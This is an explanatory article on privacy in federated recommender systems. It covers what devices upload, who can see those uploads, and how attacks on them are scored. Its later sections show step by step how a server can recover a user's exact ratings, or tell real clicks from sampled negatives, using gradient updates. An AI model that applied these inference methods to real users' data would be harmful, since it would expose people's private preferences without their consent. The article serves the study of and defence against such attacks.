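# Privacy of item preferences in federated recommender systems: attacks, protections and consequences

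## How a federated recommender works and what leaves the device

A recommender system uses the past choices of a person and many others to predict which films, songs, products or places that person will want. A conventional recommender gathers everyone's ratings and clicks on one server and trains a model there. A federated recommender trains the same sort of model without gathering the data. Each participant, such as a user's phone or a whole company, trains on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a server, which merges the changes from many participants into one shared model. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rigorous data locality" for the principle that a user's records never leave that user's device.

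Each participant keeps its records and sends an *update* computed from them. Whether preferences stay private therefore depends on what the update contains, which depends on how the model makes its predictions.

### Matrix factorisation

Most federated recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from everybody's choices without needing to know what any item is about. These choices can be laid out in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Almost all of the cells are blank, and the model predicts what belongs in them. *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (Perifanis and Efraimidis, 2021) reports that 93.7% of the cells are empty in MovieLens 100K, a small collection of film ratings that researchers use as a test bed, with 943 users and 1,682 films.

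Matrix factorisation does this by giving every user and every item a short list of numbers, an *embedding*. In the notation of He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, the predicted score of user $u$ for item $i$ is the dot product of the two lists:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_u$ is the user embedding, $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the item embedding, and $K$ is their common length, which ranges from a handful of numbers to 256 in the systems below. The recommender multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means a good match.

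Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training starts from random values, compares each predicted score with the real one, and nudges both embeddings so as to shrink the error. For a rating $r_{ui}$ and a squared error, one step on the item embedding is

$$\mathbf{q}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{q}_i + \eta\,(r_{ui} - \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_u$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (The formula leaves out a small penalty that real systems add to keep the numbers from growing.) If the prediction was too low, the item's embedding shifts in the direction of the user's embedding; if it was too high, it shifts the opposite way; and the bigger the miss, the longer the step. The user embedding moves by the same rule with the roles swapped.

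### One training round

A user embedding affects only that user's scores, whereas everybody's scores depend on the item embeddings. So the model splits cleanly into a private part and a shared part. Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*, built the first federated version on that split, and most later systems keep its outline. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021), in *How to Put Users in Control of their Data*, name the steps of a round distribution, computation, transmission and aggregation:

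1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current item embeddings.
2. Each device trains on its own records, adjusting its user embedding and its copy of the item embeddings.
3. The user embedding stays on the device. The changed item embeddings go back.
4. The server averages what it receives into a new set of item embeddings and begins the next round.

Suppose the catalogue has five films, each embedding has two numbers, and one user has rated two of the films, giving A five stars and D one star. Her user embedding is (2, 1) after its own adjustment, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1.

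| Film | Her rating | Embedding received | Predicted score | Embedding sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (1.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | **(1.4, 1.2)** |
| B | none | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| C | none | (2.0, 0.5) | 4.5 | (2.0, 0.5) |
| D | 1 | (1.5, 0.0) | 3.0 | **(1.1, −0.2)** |
| E | none | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | (1.0, 0.5) |

The model had predicted three stars for both of the films she rated. This was two stars too low for A, so A's row moves by 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). It was two stars too high for D, so D's row moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With the new rows, her predicted scores are 4.0 and 2.0, closer to her actual ratings. The phone returns rows B, C and E unchanged because she has not rated those films. The update therefore reveals something about her, even though no rating has left the phone. To make a recommendation, the phone computes the dot products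 itself and suggests C, the unrated film with the highest score.

Some systems return the new values of the embeddings, and others return gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the averaging rule for both. The server gets nearly the same information either way, because it sent out the old values and can subtract them from the new ones. In federated averaging, the usual rule, the server also weights each participant by the size of its local dataset, so the device also sends the number of training examples it holds.

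Federated averaging dilutes updates to an item's embedding when many devices leave that embedding unchanged. Perifanis and Efraimidis give an example with a single item whose embedding is one number, 0.04. One device, with 150 items in its history, changes the number to 0.047. A second device, with 170 items in its history but not this one, returns 0.04 unchanged. Federated averaging, weighted by history size, yields 0.0433, which cancels about half of the first device's change. They propose averaging each item's embedding only over the devices that changed it, which here gives 0.047. On MovieLens 100K this raised the hit rate (the share of users whose held-out film landed in the top ten of a list of about a hundred) from 0.56 to 0.59, and on a set of New York check-ins from 0.16 to 0.21. However, the server then has to know how many devices updated each item, so in their full design the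 devices also send that information, under a cryptographic mask. As often happens, a change made to improve accuracy also changed what leaves the device.

### Ratings, clicks and sampled negatives

The five-film example used *explicit feedback*, in which the user said what she thought of each film. Most services have far more *implicit feedback*, such as clicks, purchases and viewing. Both are common in research. Zhang and colleagues list 15 matrix factorisation systems, 11 of which learn from ratings, and 24 neural systems, 14 of which learn from implicit feedback.

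Implicit feedback is easy to collect and hard to read. He and colleagues code it as 1 where a user has interacted with an item and 0 everywhere else, and warn that a 1 does not mean the user liked the item, nor a 0 that the user disliked it. Perhaps the user never heard of it. In the click version of the example, film D counts as a 1, because she watched it, even though she hated it. (This is no caricature. When Ammad-ud-din and colleagues converted the MovieLens ratings into implicit feedback, they set every rating to 1 whatever its value.)

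If a device trained only on the items its user had clicked, every target would be 1, and the model could fit the data almost perfectly by predicting 1 for everything in the catalogue. The training data therefore also needs some items with a target of 0.

Ammad-ud-din and colleagues take all of them. Their device trains on the whole catalogue and gives each clicked item extra weight, $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, on the ground that a click is better evidence than the lack of one. The quantity it reports for item $i$ is

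$$f(u,i) = c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - \mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{y}_i)\,\mathbf{x}_u$$

in which $\mathbf{x}_u$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the user and item embeddings and $p_{ui}$ is the 1 or 0. For an item she never clicked, $p_{ui}$ is 0 and the weight is 1, which leaves minus the predicted score times her embedding. That is rarely zero. So in the original system practically every row moves in every round, clicked or not.

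Most later systems take a sample instead. The device picks some items at random from those its user never touched and trains on these *sampled negatives* as if the user had rejected them. He et al. draw a fresh batch in each pass over the data, and found that about three to six negatives for each real interaction worked best. Perifanis and Efraimidis use four. Anelli et al. need only one, because their model learns from pairs and only has to rank the item the user chose above the one they didn't.

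Sampling affects which rows change. If the phone in the example draws B as a negative, rows A, B and D change, two because she watched the films and one because of a random draw. C and E still return unchanged. The average user of MovieLens 100K has 106 interactions, and four negatives for each add 424 more items. If the device draws the negatives only once and without repeats, about 530 of the 1,682 rows change, and one in five of those reflects something the user did.

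### Neural and graph-based versions

A dot product combines two embeddings in a fixed way, so He and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns from the data how to turn them into a score. The network's weights are a third set of parameters, alongside the user and item embeddings. In the federated version by Perifanis and Efraimidis, the user embedding stays on the device, while the item embeddings and the network weights go to the server. A device changes only the embeddings of items in its training data, but it changes weights throughout the network, whichever items those are.

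The item embeddings usually account for most of the traffic. Perifanis and Efraimidis tested three models. One upload was 21 kilobytes for the simplest model on MovieLens 100K and 920 kilobytes for the largest model on the New York check-ins, which cover 38,333 places.

Graph-based versions depart further from the basic scheme. A graph neural network treats users and items as points, draws a line for each interaction, and makes predictions by following the lines outwards, for example from a user to the films she watched and then to other people who watched them. A single phone holds only the lines around its own user. *FedGNN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) supplies the rest through a second server, run by a third party. Each phone sends this server its user embedding and the encrypted identifiers of the items in its history. The server cannot read the identifiers, but it can tell when two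 of them match. It then sends each phone the embeddings of anonymous "neighbours" who share items with its user, and the phone adds them to its local graph.

In this design, the user embedding leaves the device and copies of it reach strangers' phones, so a recommender can be called federated even if it does not keep the user embedding on the device. *A federated graph neural network framework for privacy-preserving personalization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in which the devices also upload their user embeddings to the main server when training ends, so that it can provide the recommendations. The earlier paper states that nobody needs to trust the third party as long as it does not collude with the main server, whereas the later paper calls it a trusted server.

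### Devices and companies

So far, each participant has been a single user. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems*, call this arrangement cross-device and distinguish it from cross-platform systems, in which the participants are businesses such as online shops or social networks. A cross-device system has many participants with little data each, and their phones have limited computing power and drop out when the battery or connection fails. A cross-platform system has few participants with a lot of data each. These companies have the commercial problems of measuring what each contributes and gains, and of finding someone they all trust to run the server. Sun and colleagues suggest that companies might instead pass updates directly to one another, which would expose the updates to the other participants rather than to a central party.

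Mi and colleagues make the same distinction by the number of participants. A federation of devices has as many participants as users, while a federation of organisations has far fewer, and each organisation's platform holds the data of all its users. This affects what an update can reveal. A phone's update reflects one person's taste, whereas a shop's update combines the dealings of all its customers, so it is a poor guide to any one of them but may indicate what the shop sells. Some company federations combine different facts about the same customers, rather than the same kind of facts about different customers, and need other protocols. Zhang and colleagues report that cross-device research dominates the field, and their own survey mostly covers that kind.

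### What the approach promised, and what systems share now

In January 2019, Ammad-ud-din and colleagues at Huawei's research centre in Helsinki applied federated learning to collaborative filtering, partly for legal reasons. Google had already proposed federated learning for neural networks, in tasks such as image recognition and language modelling. The Helsinki group read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring a company to get people's consent before collecting their data, though the regulation also accepts other legal grounds. They argued that many people never consent, that a recommender with little data recommends badly, and that a company would no longer need to ask for consent if the data stayed on the device.

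They promised accuracy and privacy but tested only accuracy. On a larger MovieLens set, with 6,040 users, the share of good suggestions in the top ten was 0.3008 for the central model and 0.2993 for the federated one. Across all their measures, the average gap was under half a percent. This design should nearly match a central model, because every device reports in every round and the server adds up the same gradient that a central model would compute. Some later designs lose more accuracy. Perifanis and Efraimidis train a neural model on a few dozen devices at a time and let each one run for two passes before averaging. Their hit rate was 0.61 against 0.69 for the central version on MovieLens 100K, and 0.63 against 0.89 on a set of music-listening data.

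The 2019 paper concludes that the federated model matches the standard one "while fully preserving the user's privacy". The paper's reasons are that the raw data never leave the device and that the server can add up gradients without knowing who sent them. It does not try to recover anything from the gradients and leaves attacks to future work. Later surveys are more careful, though not always consistent. Mi and colleagues first describe what the server collects as "privacy-free parameters", then warn some pages later that uploaded gradients can reveal what users did. Zhang and colleagues include encrypted updates in their definition of a federated recommender, which would exclude the 2019 system because it sent its gradients unencrypted. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey of attempts to find out whose data trained a model, states that keeping data local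 does not necessarily prevent leakage.

The field has grown quickly since 2019, and Mi and colleagues find that most of the work is still on plain collaborative filtering. The original split between local and shared parameters is also still in use. *Dynamic Feature-Embedding Communication via Codebook Distillation for Federated Recommendation* (2026) calls it "a common practice" to keep the user parameters local and let the server aggregate the item parameters or other public ones. In *FedHUR* (2026), for instance, each device uploads its matrix of item embeddings and no other part of the model.

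Designs differ on whether the scoring function, which turns two embeddings into a prediction, leaves the device. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026), devices upload it along with the item embeddings. *MDiffFR* (2025) keeps it on the device, on the grounds that it involves sensitive information about the user, as the user embedding does. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) also withholds it from the server, and adds that devices should not be able to infer detailed item descriptions from what the server sends, because those descriptions are commercial assets.

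A few recent designs change what devices and the server exchange. In *Learning to Collaborate via Structures* (2026), a device uploads the embeddings of the items its user has interacted with and receives only a label for each item in the catalogue, identifying its cluster of similar items. This reduces what the server sends, but the device still uploads item embeddings, and which ones it uploads now depends on the user's history. *CollabBank* (2026) uses a pretrained language model to sort items into a small number of groups by meaning, and devices share compact summaries of their users' histories over those groups.

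## Who can see the updates, what they want to know and how an attack is scored

To judge whether a federated recommender keeps preferences private, we first need to know who could obtain an update and what they would already know. The company that sent out the model can learn a great deal from an update that a stranger could not interpret, because the company has more to compare it with.

### Who might be looking

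Most of the research assumes an *honest-but-curious server*, one that follows the protocol exactly but whose operator analyses whatever arrives. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who has the item embeddings the server sent out and the ones each device sent back. The operator also knows the training settings, such as the step size and the number of sampled negatives per real interaction, because the server chose them and broadcast them to everyone.

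Yuan and colleagues assume that the operator has neither the user embedding nor any part of the user's history, since with either one it could train a model of the user and infer the rest. This assumption fits some designs better than others. In FedGNN, for example, user embeddings leave the device. Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2021) point out in *Federated Reconstruction* that a server with someone's user embedding can trivially work out which items suit that person.

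Real operators often know more. Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr (2025), in *RAIFLE*, observe that a company running a recommender normally knows which items it showed to each user. Ways to hide this exist, but Pham and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive to run at scale. The operator may also know which items are popular, or the age and gender of some users. In the experiments of *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022), the attacker learns from a random share of users whose attributes it already has. Yuan and colleagues note that the operator can also store an update and analyse it later without the user ever noticing.

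A *dishonest server* departs from the protocol. Its operator can send out a doctored model, or alter the items' features so that each item leaves a recognisable trace in the update. The operator can also fill a round with fake participants to defeat secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates and so stops a merely curious operator from reading any single one. If 99 of the 100 devices in a round belong to the operator and all report zero, the sum is the one real person's update.

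The other participants see the shared model. A phone gets new item embeddings at the start of each round and can subtract the old ones, but the difference combines the changes from everyone who took part. Combining changes hides much less in a small federation. If two shops train together, each can subtract its own contribution from the average to recover the other's. When participants send updates directly to one another, the updates aren't combined first, so each recipient sees the sender's individual changes.

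An eavesdropper on the network learns the least, because ordinary encryption hides everything except the timing and size of each message. If a device sends only the rows it changed, however, a longer message suggests that the user has a longer history.

An employee or an intruder in the data centre is more of a worry. Apple's engineers acknowledge in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) that storing individual updates raises this risk. Apple's devices therefore encrypt each update with a key specific to the training round, and the service that merges the updates holds the matching key only briefly. The engineers say that Google's comparable system adds up the updates in memory and stores only the total, so there is no per-device log to steal.

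### What they might want to know

"Preferences" covers several different targets. The viewer in the five-film example gave film A five stars and film D one star, and an attacker might be after any of the following:

| Target | What a successful attacker learns about her |
|---|---|
| Items in the update | She trained on A and D |
| Which of them she liked | She liked A and disliked D |
| Exact ratings | Five stars for A, one for D |
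| Favourite categories | She mostly watches thrillers, say |
| Personal attributes | Her probable age or gender |

When the data are clicks instead of ratings, the second target becomes *interaction inference*: working out which items in the update the user interacted with and which the device added as sampled negatives. *Preference profiling* means working out the most and least common categories, for a shop as well as for a person. Results for one target don't carry over to another. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise added on the device protected personal attributes, but they found that the same kind of defence stopped interaction inference only by greatly reducing accuracy.

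Researchers usually classify interaction inference as "membership inference", which means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. The label is slightly inaccurate here. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sampled negatives are also used in training, so showing that an item was in the training data does not show that the user chose it.

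The server can get the bare list of items just by checking which rows changed. How much the list reveals depends on the number of negatives. If there are none, as in the five-film example, the list is the user's viewing history. When there are four negatives for each real interaction, most of the items are decoys, so Yuan and colleagues call knowing the list "meaningless".

That seems a bit strong. The average MovieLens 100K user's list has about 530 films on it, and if the device trains on her whole history, the list rules out the other 1,150 or so. It also gets more informative with repetition if the device draws new negatives each round. The 424 negatives come from 1,576 films she hasn't watched, so each of those films has a 27% chance of turning up in any one round. The chance of its turning up five rounds in a row is about 0.14%. An operator who kept only the films present in all five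 lists would be left with her 106 real ones and, on average, two strays. (In a very large system this may rarely come up: Singhal and colleagues note that a server choosing from an enormous population is unlikely to pick the same device repeatedly.)

Mi and colleagues note that too many decoys reduce accuracy and clog the connection, while too few expose the user's preferences.

A very large catalogue makes the problem worse. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Submodel Learning*, worked with Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, which had roughly two billion goods. The full set of item embeddings would take up about 134 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. In their design, a phone downloads only the rows for goods in its user's history, perhaps a hundred of them. But requesting those rows from the server reveals which goods are in the history before any training has happened.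 Summing the updates wouldn't help much, because shoppers' histories overlap so little. With 100 phones in a round, there was an 86.7% chance that the combined change to a given row came from a single phone. Niu and colleagues added a protective scheme for this reason.

### Which systems have reached real users

Few organisations have described training a recommendation or ranking model federatedly on real users' devices, and what their servers collect varies a good deal.

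The clearest case is Google's, where Singhal and colleagues trained matrix factorisation models to suggest GIFs and stickers in a mobile keyboard app with hundreds of millions of federated participants. The catalogues ranged from hundreds of items to tens of thousands, and clicks on the suggestions rose by 29.3%. Each phone rebuilds its user embedding whenever it takes part and can discard it afterwards. It sends back its changes to the item embeddings and the number of examples it used. The researchers leave differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one participant, to future work. Of the deployments described here, this one's updates most resemble those in the five-film example.

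Apple has reported two systems. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that helps an assistant pick which app should handle a request such as "play music". Each device adds noise to its update and encrypts it before sending it to the server. In a two-week trial on about 15 million devices, the assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6% less often. Apple's earlier system tuned the ranking of news articles. Each device tested random settings, such as how quickly an article's score should fade, on its own reading records and reported how well each setting predicted what the user had read. The server received much less than in the later system, getting millions of pairs of settings and errors but no item embeddings. In live tests, daily article views rose by just under 2%.

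Mozilla used federated learning to rank the suggestions in Firefox's address bar. Its 2019 paper, *Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions*, reports that users sent only changes to the model's weights, and that they typed over half a character less per search with the trained model.

Some well-known examples are proposals or prototypes. *Using Federated Learning to Improve Brave's On-Device Recommendations While Protecting Your Privacy*, by Minto and Haller, proposed a federated recommender for the Brave browser's news feed, which relied on hand-written rules at the time. Minto, Haller and colleagues (2021) described the technical version in *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback*. Each report contains only the position of one number in the item gradients and one randomised bit. A proxy removes the sender's address and shuffles the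 report with other people's, so the server can't tell which reports came from the same user. But the researchers tested this on MovieLens, and a January 2022 copy of Brave's page about the news feed describes ranking stories only on the device. The University of Cambridge, the federated learning company Flower and Brave did recruit real users for a separate pilot, but its model learned when to show an advertisement, not which one.

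The Taobao system was also a prototype. Niu and colleagues ran it on 30 days of user data while Alibaba's actual recommenders stayed in the cloud. The 2019 Huawei paper also reports experiments on stored data, not a live service. Phone hardware is one reason for the gap between experiments and live services. Hejazinia, Huba and colleagues at Meta wrote in *FEL* (2022) that large ranking and recommendation models needed more resources than phones could offer.

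There seems to be no public record of anyone using these attacks on a live federated recommender. None of the organisations above reports such an attack, and both Yuan and colleagues and Pham and colleagues ran theirs as experiments. This is only weak reassurance, because an honest-but-curious operator would leave nothing for a user to detect.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose an update covers 100 items, of which the user liked 20 and the device added 80 as sampled negatives. The attacker knows the ratio, so it names 20 items as liked. If it guesses at random, about four of the 20 will be right.

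The usual score is *F1*, which combines two fractions. *Precision* is the share of the named items that the user really liked, and *recall* is the share of the liked items that the attacker named:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When the attacker names exactly as many items as the user liked, precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the share of named items that the user liked. Guessing scores 0.2. Yuan and colleagues' attack averaged an F1 of 0.59 against a neural recommender on MovieLens 100K, which corresponds to about 12 correct items out of 20.

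Other strategies show how F1 behaves:

| Attacker's strategy | Items named | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Name everything | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Name only two near-certainties | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Analyse the update | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An attacker who names every item has learned nothing about the user, yet its F1 is well above that of random guessing. An F1 somewhat above 0.2 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a leak. F1 can also understate a leak. The cautious attacker identifies two of the user's real choices without a mistake, which could be enough to embarrass someone, but its F1 is lower than that of random guessing.

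F1 also depends on the number of negatives per liked item. With one negative instead of four, random guessing would score 0.5, so comparing F1 scores from two systems requires knowing the ratio in each.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is an even worse way to score an attack. In the example, an attacker who guessed that the user liked nothing would label 80 of the 100 items correctly, while the one who found 12 of the 20 liked items would label 84 correctly.

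An attack's score also depends on what the attacker knew at the start. Yuan and colleagues' full attack, which starts with no labels, averaged 0.59. The survey by He, Chen and colleagues reports over 90% accuracy for the attack, but that figure matches a preliminary test in which the attacker already knew the correct label of every item in the user's data except one. Random guessing on that one item would have scored 50%.

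*AUC* avoids the problem of how many items to name. The attacker ranks all the items from most to least likely, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen liked item ranks above a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the ratio of negatives to liked items. But AUC measures the whole ranking, while the cautious attacker only cares about the top. The survey therefore recommends also reporting how many liked items an attack finds when it wrongly names only 1%, or 0.1%, of the negatives. A single user's update has too few negatives to measure this (one mistake among 80 is 1.25%), so testers have to pool the results of many users.

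### Averages and popular items

Pooling and averaging can hide the people most at risk. An average F1 of 0.59 over ten users might mean that everyone scored about 0.59, or that nine scored 0.55 and one scored 0.95. In the second case, the attacker found 19 of that last person's 20 liked items. Yuan and colleagues sorted the MovieLens users into 20 groups by number of interactions and found that users with fewer interactions were more exposed. A useful assessment would therefore report scores for the most exposed users as well as the mean.

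An attack's accuracy can also vary between items. In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that existing attacks performed poorly on rarely chosen items, because there is little information about them. They studied recommenders in general rather than federated ones. An attack's good average might therefore come mostly from popular items, even though an obscure film on a sensitive subject might reveal much more about a viewer than the most popular film of the year.

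Popular items also make random guessing too easy a baseline to beat. Users choose popular items more often than others, but devices usually draw negatives evenly from the rest of the catalogue, so a popular item in an update is more likely than average to be a real choice. Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 items, 100 of them are hits, and half of the user's 20 liked items are hits. About seven of the 80 negatives will be hits too. Using only the list of items in the update and a popularity chart, without looking at the embeddings, an attacker can name all 17 hits plus three other items at random. About ten of those guesses will be right, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.5.

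This result depends heavily on the assumed half, and the real share varies between catalogues, so testers need to measure the popularity baseline on the same data as the attack. Yuan and colleagues compared their attack with random guessing and a simple clustering method, but not with popularity alone. When they gave the attacker a list of the most popular tenth of the items, its scores improved in most cases.

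## Why an update reveals a user's ratings

An attacker can make a decent guess at what someone likes from just a list of changed items and a popularity chart. The changes themselves reveal much more. When a matrix factorisation model learns from ratings, the server can sometimes use little more than school algebra to work out exactly how many stars a user gave each film.

### Every row points along the user embedding

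Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the user embedding, $\mathbf{v}_j$ for the embedding of item $j$ and $r_j$ for the user's rating of it. Apart from the step size, the change a device makes to item $j$ is

$$\mathbf{G}_j = (r_j - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The bracket is a single number, the error in the predicted rating, so every row the device changes moves by a multiple of the same hidden list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$. In the five-film example, film A's row moved by (0.4, 0.2) and film D's by (−0.4, −0.2). Both are multiples of (2, 1), the user embedding, which is meant to stay on the phone.

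(Published versions of the formula differ in sign and by a factor of two. Many also include the small penalty that keeps the numbers from growing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*, write out the version with the penalty, which depends only on the item embedding and a training setting. The server knows both and can subtract it.)

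Any one row therefore gives the server the direction of $\mathbf{u}$, but not its length, because a long embedding with a small error produces the same row as a short embedding with a large one. Write $\mathbf{u} = s\,\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction (scaled to length 1) and $s$ is the unknown scale. Let $g_j$ be the length of $\mathbf{G}_j$, with a minus sign if it points against $\mathbf{d}$. The prediction error is then $g_j/s$, and the rating is the error plus the prediction:

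$$r_j = \frac{g_j}{s} + s\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The server knows everything on the right except $s$, which is the same for every item. If a user has rated 200 films, learning $s$ lets the server compute all 200 ratings.

### A worked example with one update

In an invented example, a user has rated two films with embeddings (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the user's device sends the gradients (2.64, 3.52) and (−1.44, −1.92).

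Both gradients lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their signed lengths are 4.4 and −2.4. The formula above gives the two ratings as

$$r_1 = \frac{4.4}{s} + 1.4\,s \qquad\qquad r_2 = -\frac{2.4}{s} + 1.1\,s$$

The server can now try different scales:

| Scale $s$ | Rating of film 1 | Rating of film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | −1.3 |
| 1.57 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| **2** | **5** | **1** |
| 3 | 5.67 | 2.5 |

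If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, only $s = 2$ works. A negative $s$ would make film 1's rating negative. For positive $s$, the first formula never falls below about 4.96, so film 1 must have five stars. The formula gives 5 when $s$ is 2 or about 1.57, but 1.57 would give film 2 a rating of 0.2. So the user gave film 1 five stars and film 2 one star, and her user embedding is (1.2, 1.6).

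One round was enough here because ratings come in whole stars. The search is easy to automate. For each of the first film's five possible ratings, the formula is a quadratic equation with at most two solutions, so there are at most ten scales to test on the other films. With only two films, a wrong scale might give whole-number ratings by chance, but this is very unlikely with twenty. The search needs precise gradients, because rounding or added noise would make it harder to rule out wrong scales that give almost whole numbers.

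### Why two updates are enough

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, showed that a second update from the same user can supply the missing number even if ratings aren't whole numbers. Their argument relies on the fact that the device also adjusts the user embedding between the two updates, by a rule the server knows:

$$\mathbf{u}' = \mathbf{u} + \eta \sum_j (r_j - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

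Here $\eta$ is the step size, the sum runs over the rated items, and a prime marks the second round. This seems to add more unknowns, but each error in the sum equals $g_j/s$, so

$$\mathbf{u}' = s\,\mathbf{d} + \frac{\eta}{s} \sum_j g_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The new user embedding also depends only on $s$. Meanwhile the user's rating of item $j$ hasn't changed, so the expressions for it in the two rounds must agree. For any entry $k$ of the embeddings,

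$$\frac{G_{jk}}{u_k} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{G'_{jk}}{u'_k} + \mathbf{u}'\cdot\mathbf{v}'_j$$

This is one equation with one unknown. Chai and colleagues propose solving it with Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an initial guess, and then using the solution to compute the ratings.

They observe that a solution must exist, because the true scale is one, but they don't show that it is the only one. In the example, the direction of the second update settles the matter. With a step size of 0.1, the new user embedding is

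$$\mathbf{u}' = \left(0.6\,s + \frac{0.32}{s},\;\; 0.8\,s + \frac{0.2}{s}\right)$$

The gradients in the second round are all multiples of the new user embedding, and the server observes that their entries are in the ratio 4 to 5. Setting the two entries above in that ratio gives $s^2 = 4$, so the scale is 2 or −2. It must be 2, because −2 would make the ratings −5 and −1. This time the server did not need to assume that ratings are whole numbers of stars.

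The proof assumes that the server can read each user's gradients individually and recognise that two of them came from the same person. It also assumes that the device takes exactly one plain gradient step per round, on the same ratings each time. In the journal version of *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2020) add the step size and the penalty to the equations, so the server must know those too, though it normally sets them itself. Sun and colleagues write in their survey that gradients from two consecutive rounds reveal a user's ratings, but they omit most of these conditions.

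The argument still works if the user embedding stays unchanged on a phone for a month between two consecutive training rounds, because the server can keep the item embeddings from both. It fails in a system like Google's keyboard recommender, where the phone rebuilds its user embedding each time it takes part, so the second user embedding doesn't follow from the first by a single known step.

*Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the user embedding as constant once training has nearly finished, because it hardly changes by then, and combines the gradients from several steps. But the item embeddings also hardly change by then, so successive gradients are nearly identical and each new one adds little information.

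### Clicks and sampled negatives

With click data the server's task is to tell real choices from sampled negatives. Models trained on clicks often turn the dot product into a probability $\hat{p}_j$ between 0 and 1, and train with *cross-entropy loss*, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The gradient for item $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_j} = (\hat{p}_j - y_j)\,\mathbf{u}$$

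where $y_j$ is 1 for a real interaction and 0 for a sampled negative. Again every row is a multiple of $\mathbf{u}$. But the predicted probability is always below 1 and above 0, so the bracket is negative for every item the user chose and positive for every sampled negative. The two kinds of item move in exactly opposite directions.

Training moves each item's embedding against its gradient. If the user embedding is again (1.2, 1.6), an item the user clicked, with a predicted probability of 0.7, moves by the step size times 0.3 × (1.2, 1.6) = (0.36, 0.48). A sampled negative with a predicted probability of 0.4 moves by the step size times −0.4 × (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.48, −0.64), which is in the opposite direction. The server can therefore sort the whole update into two groups by comparing the direction of each row with that of any other, without working out the scale or the user embedding.

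(Ratings are less convenient for this purpose. There the direction shows only whether the user rated a film above or below the model's prediction, and a four-star film can fall on either side.)

After sorting the items, the server still has to decide which group the user chose. It needs information beyond the gradients to do this, because if we reverse the sign of the user embedding and swap all the labels, each predicted probability $\hat{p}_j$ becomes $1 - \hat{p}_j$ and every gradient is unchanged.

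The usual clue is the size of the groups. If a device draws four negatives for each real interaction, one group is four times as large as the other, and the smaller one contains the user's real choices. Size doesn't help when the device draws only one negative per interaction, as in the system that *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses to study a different threat, the manipulation of recommendations by fake users. The server could then compare the item lists from several rounds, if the device draws new negatives each time.

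Some models make it easier for the server to infer a user's choices. In *FedeRank*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2020) train a model on pairs of chosen and unchosen items. They point out that the server can reconstruct the pairs because the two items in each pair receive changes of equal size and opposite sign. Their model also gives each item a *bias*, a number added to its score for every user. Training on a pair raises the chosen item's bias and lowers the other's, so the sign of the change in bias identifies the chosen item even when the groups are the same size.

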